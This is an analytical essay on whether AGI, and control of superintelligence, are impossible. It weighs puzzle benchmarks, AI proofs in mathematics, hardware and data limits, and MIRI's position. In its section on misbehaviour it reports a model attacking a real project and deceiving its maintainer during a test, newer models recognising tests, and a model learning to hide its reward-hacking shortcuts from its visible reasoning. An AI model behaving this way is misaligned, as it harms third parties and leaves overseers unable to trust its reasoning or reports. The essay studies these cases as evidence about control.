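A longer slowdown would therefore require an agreement, which depends on each party being able to check that the others comply. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories follow. It proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that careful companies do not fall behind. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the proposal did not settle who would verify compliance. Anthropic's delay has the same weakness. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original starting date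 and decides when the safety work is finished.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures against cheating. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it relies on world leaders putting aside politics and self-interest. That is a judgement about what leaders are likely to do. Competition has left single companies room for delays of weeks. Longer delays would need an enforceable agreement, which does not exist but which governments could still make. The evidence so far shows that a long slowdown is difficult and may not happen, but it does not show that one is impossible.

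### Which arguments depend on training

Most of these arguments apply equally to programmed and learned systems. Ashby's law covers any regulator, and Perrow was writing about industrial plants. People could lose influence to hand-written programs if those programs did their jobs well enough, and companies would race to build any profitable machine.

Landry and Ellen limit their argument to machinery that learns, because it keeps changing in ways nobody specified. Hendrycks's argument could also apply to programs written by hand, since developers copy those that succeed, but it is stronger for learned systems. Training produces traits that no one designed, and a harmful trait can spread through many copies of a model before anyone notices.

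## Arguments from observed failures and limited resources

Many people argue for impossibility more simply, by pointing to mistakes that AI systems keep making or to resources that are running out. These arguments are empirical, so new results can strengthen or weaken them, and many new results appeared in 2026.

### What a success or a failure proves

"No machine can do this" is a claim about every possible machine, so one machine that does it refutes the claim. Failures are much weaker evidence for the claim, because the next machine may be different. Fox recalls predictions by prominent computer scientists that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. Machines later did both. These cases show how easily experts mistake their own failure to think of a method for a limit on machines, though they don't prove that every such prediction is wrong. The only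 limits on machines that Fox accepts are the limits of Turing machines and the laws of physics.

Repeated failure is stronger evidence of a real limit when the attempts were varied and competent. Suppose a model fails a task 25 times out of 25. A model with an 11% chance of success on each attempt would do this about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The failures are therefore evidence against a high success rate but not a modest one, and only for that model with those instructions. The case for a real limit would be stronger if 25 capable teams had tried different methods and all had failed.

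A single failure refutes any claim that a system is under perfect control. It doesn't show that nobody can control such systems, just as one plane crash doesn't show that nobody can fly safely. In principle, one success would refute the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence. But there would be no date on which that success was complete, because a machine that has behaved well for ten years may misbehave in the eleventh. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so all the evidence comes from weaker systems.

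### Apple's puzzle experiments

A well-known argument from failure concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave such models four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other three puzzles involve swapping two sets of checkers, ferrying people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

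The researchers compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that did not write out their reasoning. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for all the models. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

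In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the failures on the design of the experiments. In the river puzzle, each traveller has an agent and may not be with anyone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Lawsen also blamed the token limit, because a full list of moves, at about ten tokens a move, takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

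These objections remove only some of the evidence. Most models had already failed with fewer than nine disks, when the list of moves would have fitted easily. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early on purpose, and quotes one that broke off to avoid making its answer too long. That doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Writing the program is also a different task from carrying it out, and the models had probably seen the standard program many times in training.

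The failures don't fit LeCun's formula for accumulating errors either. If every move carried the same risk of a mistake, the first mistake would come at about the same point however many disks there were. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the river puzzle was hard because large examples of it are rare on the web. If so, the failures depend partly on what the models had learned, which further training can change.

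A hand-written program of a few lines solves Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, so the study cannot show a limit on computers in general. It is good evidence that the learned systems it tested, which dated from early 2025 and worked without tools, were unreliable at long, exact procedures. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning. Later models had to be tested to find out whether the failures pointed to a deeper barrier.

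### Records in examinations and mathematics

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in January 2025, kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. The best score on the full set in their paper was 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model could use tools, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but tools alone would hardly explain so large a difference.

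Progress in mathematics was more surprising. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said on a podcast by the research group Epoch AI that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto considers Litt's assessment obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

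In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's Noam Brown as saying that attempts on other major problems had failed, that the model had not yet solved any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and that the company had not spent much on each attempt. The next month OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

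On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, whereas the models that Apple tested earlier went wrong within a few hundred moves. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step of the proof with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

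djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. People took part in some of this work, which matters for what it refutes. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. Alpöge chose the direction of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude took over much of the work, so the credit is shared. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture worked autonomously, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results like this one as an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics.

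Counterexamples, which can come from a fast search without much theory, were a minority of AI's math results in both samples examined here. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21%, for the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

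OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they made no progress, or too little to publish, on roughly nine out of ten. The company has not disclosed which ones. Even a complete list would be weak evidence of a permanent limit, because each published result took, on average, only about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by one of the company's public models. Problems that several different models failed to solve in far longer attempts would be better evidence of where the limits are.

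### Work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematical proofs and exam answers, and how well it does on open-ended ones. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society at a pace set by how quickly people and organisations change, and they do not argue that AGI is impossible.

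One explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A proof checker can score millions of attempts, and fatigue or persuasion doesn't affect its scores. But a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can run the same company a million times. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the recent results to work for anything people can test definitively, including AI research itself.

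If this explanation is right, the limit comes from how developers train models. Developers can have people or other models grade a model's work, but the model may learn to get higher grades without doing better work. People acquire judgement from a few slow, ambiguous outcomes, so physical systems can learn that way, and nobody has shown that machines can't.

The same gap makes the question harder to settle, because a proof checker such as Lean can't verify a business plan, so no single success will convince everyone. More persuasive evidence would come from trials in which clients receive work from both experts and AI systems, without knowing which is which, and judge the results some years later.

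### Limits of hardware and energy

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, based an argument against AGI on the physical limits of computers. *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer has to move data to the place where it does arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes cheap but moving data remains expensive.
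2. Steady improvement in any field requires exponentially growing resources.
3. AI escaped this for a while because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models, improved exponentially too.
4. GPUs stopped offering much better value around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as doing arithmetic with fewer digits.
5. Developers therefore have one or perhaps two years of scaling left before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

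To see how the second and third steps fit together, suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and that each equal improvement requires ten times as much computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper between one model and the next, every model costs $1 billion. If the price of computation stays the same, the next three models cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Money would run out after a few improvements, but the calculation doesn't show how many improvements AGI would require.

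The argument starts with physics. Signals take time and energy to travel, a larger memory is on average further from the processor, and a chip with more arithmetic units than its memory can supply with data leaves some of them idle. These facts limit what a chip of a given size and power can do, but they do not establish how much computation intelligence needs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics does not require a thinking system to use enormous amounts of energy, though conventional chips may need far more than a brain.

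Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support both her own brain and a larger one in her child. Even if this is true, the limit comes from human digestion and does not apply to a data centre.

The later steps of Dettmers's argument are extrapolations. He knows the subject well, having developed widely used methods for running models using numbers with fewer digits, and he may be right that GPUs have few big improvements left. But his claims that the transformer is close to physically optimal and that improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027 are predictions that engineers won't find further big improvements.

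Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and models in service often use less than 10%. Existing models were also trained on older chips, so they do not show what the newest clusters can do. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) presented both positions. Fu's figures show real but limited room for improvement. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, which is less than one step in the example above. Dettmers could add that many chips are idle because they are waiting for data.

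Later events count against part of Dettmers's case. He argued that a superintelligence would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier, because related ideas yield diminishing returns. It is hard to describe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as filling a gap. The results in mathematics also did not need huge amounts of computation once the models were trained. The tokens for OpenAI's ten solutions in August would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices of one of its public models, excluding training. It is too early to judge his forecast that scaling has one or two years left, which runs until the end of 2027.

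Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he thinks training data for robots is too expensive to collect. That expense is no obstacle to building a system that does the full range of intellectual tasks. Dettmers also takes present AI seriously, and a month after his essay he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

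### Limits of data

Language models learned mainly from text that people had written, and the supply of that text is limited. Some sceptics concluded that progress would stop when developers had used it up. This conclusion follows only if models cannot learn from anything else.

In January 2026 Dettmers described a way to make more training data. His team told a model that a working program had a bug related to a randomly chosen function. There was no such bug, but while looking for it the model found other things to improve, such as missing checks and inaccurate documentation. A second run started from a description of the change, and the team measured how far the two results agreed. The records of this work became training data, and a program with thousands of functions could supply many of them. A fairly small model trained on this data matched or beat the larger model that had produced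 the data, at least on the codebase it had specialised in.

This works because code and its documentation give a model something definite to improve. Mathematics is similar, since a proof checker can identify which of a model's own attempts are correct and can serve as reliable examples. Shortage of data is therefore a more serious limit on tasks where good examples are hard to tell from bad ones. These are largely the open-ended tasks on which AI is already weakest.

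### Misbehaviour observed in 2026

Evidence against control comes from systems that did things their developers did not want. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with internet access. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception against the person who maintained it. In October the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm had resulted.

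The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model did not attack less often, even though it often said, when the researchers asked it separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Being able to recognise harm therefore does not ensure that a model will avoid it.

The incident is weaker evidence that nobody can control such models, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks and could have withheld internet access. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests, the difficulty Santos-Grueiro described.

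Google reported a different kind of failure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The model learned not to mention its shortcuts. It discussed them openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have mistaken this decline in honesty for an improvement.

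This failure has a known cause, and Google avoids it by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A failure that developers can explain and prevent is poor evidence of impossibility. It does show that one method of control can undermine another, so adding more methods does not always make a system safer. Although Google noticed these hidden shortcuts, the failure also shows that a fall in observed misbehaviour may be misleading, because cases that nobody notices are not counted.

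The penalty problem is specific to learned systems, but people also lose control of programmed ones. Fox mentions a trading algorithm that lost the Knight Capital Group $460 million in 45 minutes. People had written its rules and still did not foresee what it would do. They were able to stop it, though. The argument that a superintelligence cannot be controlled depends on the further claim that people would not get the chance to stop it.

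### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy argues that the burden of proof lies with those who say advanced AI can be controlled, and he correctly notes that nobody has formally established that it can. He also claims that evidence from many fields indicates that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled does not support this claim. Similarly, nobody had proved in 2025 that an AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it would have been a mistake to infer that none could.

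The burden of proof makes more sense as a rule for deciding what to permit. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must show that it is safe enough, because a mistake could do great harm. If losing control of an AI system would be 1,000 times as bad as doing without the system, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below about one in 1,000. People who accept those stakes can reasonably demand strong evidence from developers without believing that control is impossible.

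Those who ask developers to show that AI can be controlled still have to say how much evidence is enough. Medicines and aircraft reach the market after trials and engineering analysis, without a formal proof that nothing can go wrong. If Yampolskiy's standard is full control with complete certainty, no developer can meet it, but people accept many other technologies that don't meet it either. Developers could try to meet a lower standard.

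In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the opposite presumption, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They base this view partly on the slow spread of earlier technologies and present it as their best guess. Their argument covers AI far more advanced than today's but not superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually conceive it. They have not met the burden of proof Yampolskiy would place on them, because they doubt that the machine he worries about is a meaningful prospect.

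### The position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that has studied the control of advanced AI for more than two decades, is often grouped with those who think control is impossible. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes a different claim. It predicts that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build a superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". The argument has five main points:

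1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can still avert the catastrophe if they act forcefully enough.

MIRI's argument is about what current methods cannot do, so it would lose its main premise if better understanding led researchers to much better methods. No amount of research would help if Yampolskiy were right that full control is impossible. For now, both positions are reasons not to build a superintelligence.

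In support of the first point, MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that developers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. It also cites Go, where AI went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AI has since followed a similar course in mathematics. But Go and mathematics both have exact rules for telling success from failure, so neither shows how quickly AI will surpass people at work that is hard to judge.

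The third point also extrapolates from models that sometimes misbehave to a superintelligence that very probably would. The incidents of 2026 give it some support, particularly the finding that a model may identify an action as harmful and take it anyway. They do not show that the problem will worsen as models improve, and the lower rate of attacks by newer Claude models may be a sign that it will not.

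### Evidence that would count

Each of these claims makes some future observations more likely than others:

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot match people at open-ended work | Clients in long blind trials rate AI's work as highly as experts' | The gap remains after developers have tried many ways of training and grading models |
| Hardware will halt progress short of AGI | Models keep improving on a fixed budget | Larger budgets and better software both stop producing gains |
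| Current methods cannot control a superintelligence | Methods developed on weaker models keep working on much stronger ones | Methods that worked on weaker models repeatedly fail on stronger ones |
| No method can control a superintelligence | Researchers find a method whose success they can explain and predict as models improve | Independent teams try very different methods, and all fail for the same underlying reason |

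For claims about control, a low rate of observed misbehaviour is useful evidence only if testers would have noticed misbehaviour when it occurred. One team can check this by training some models to misbehave secretly, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking a second team to pick them out. If the second team finds 19 of 20, a clean result on a new model is some evidence that it behaves well, but very little if the team finds only 5. Even a good score covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the first team thought of, and a model more capable than both teams might hide its misbehaviour in ways that neither had considered.
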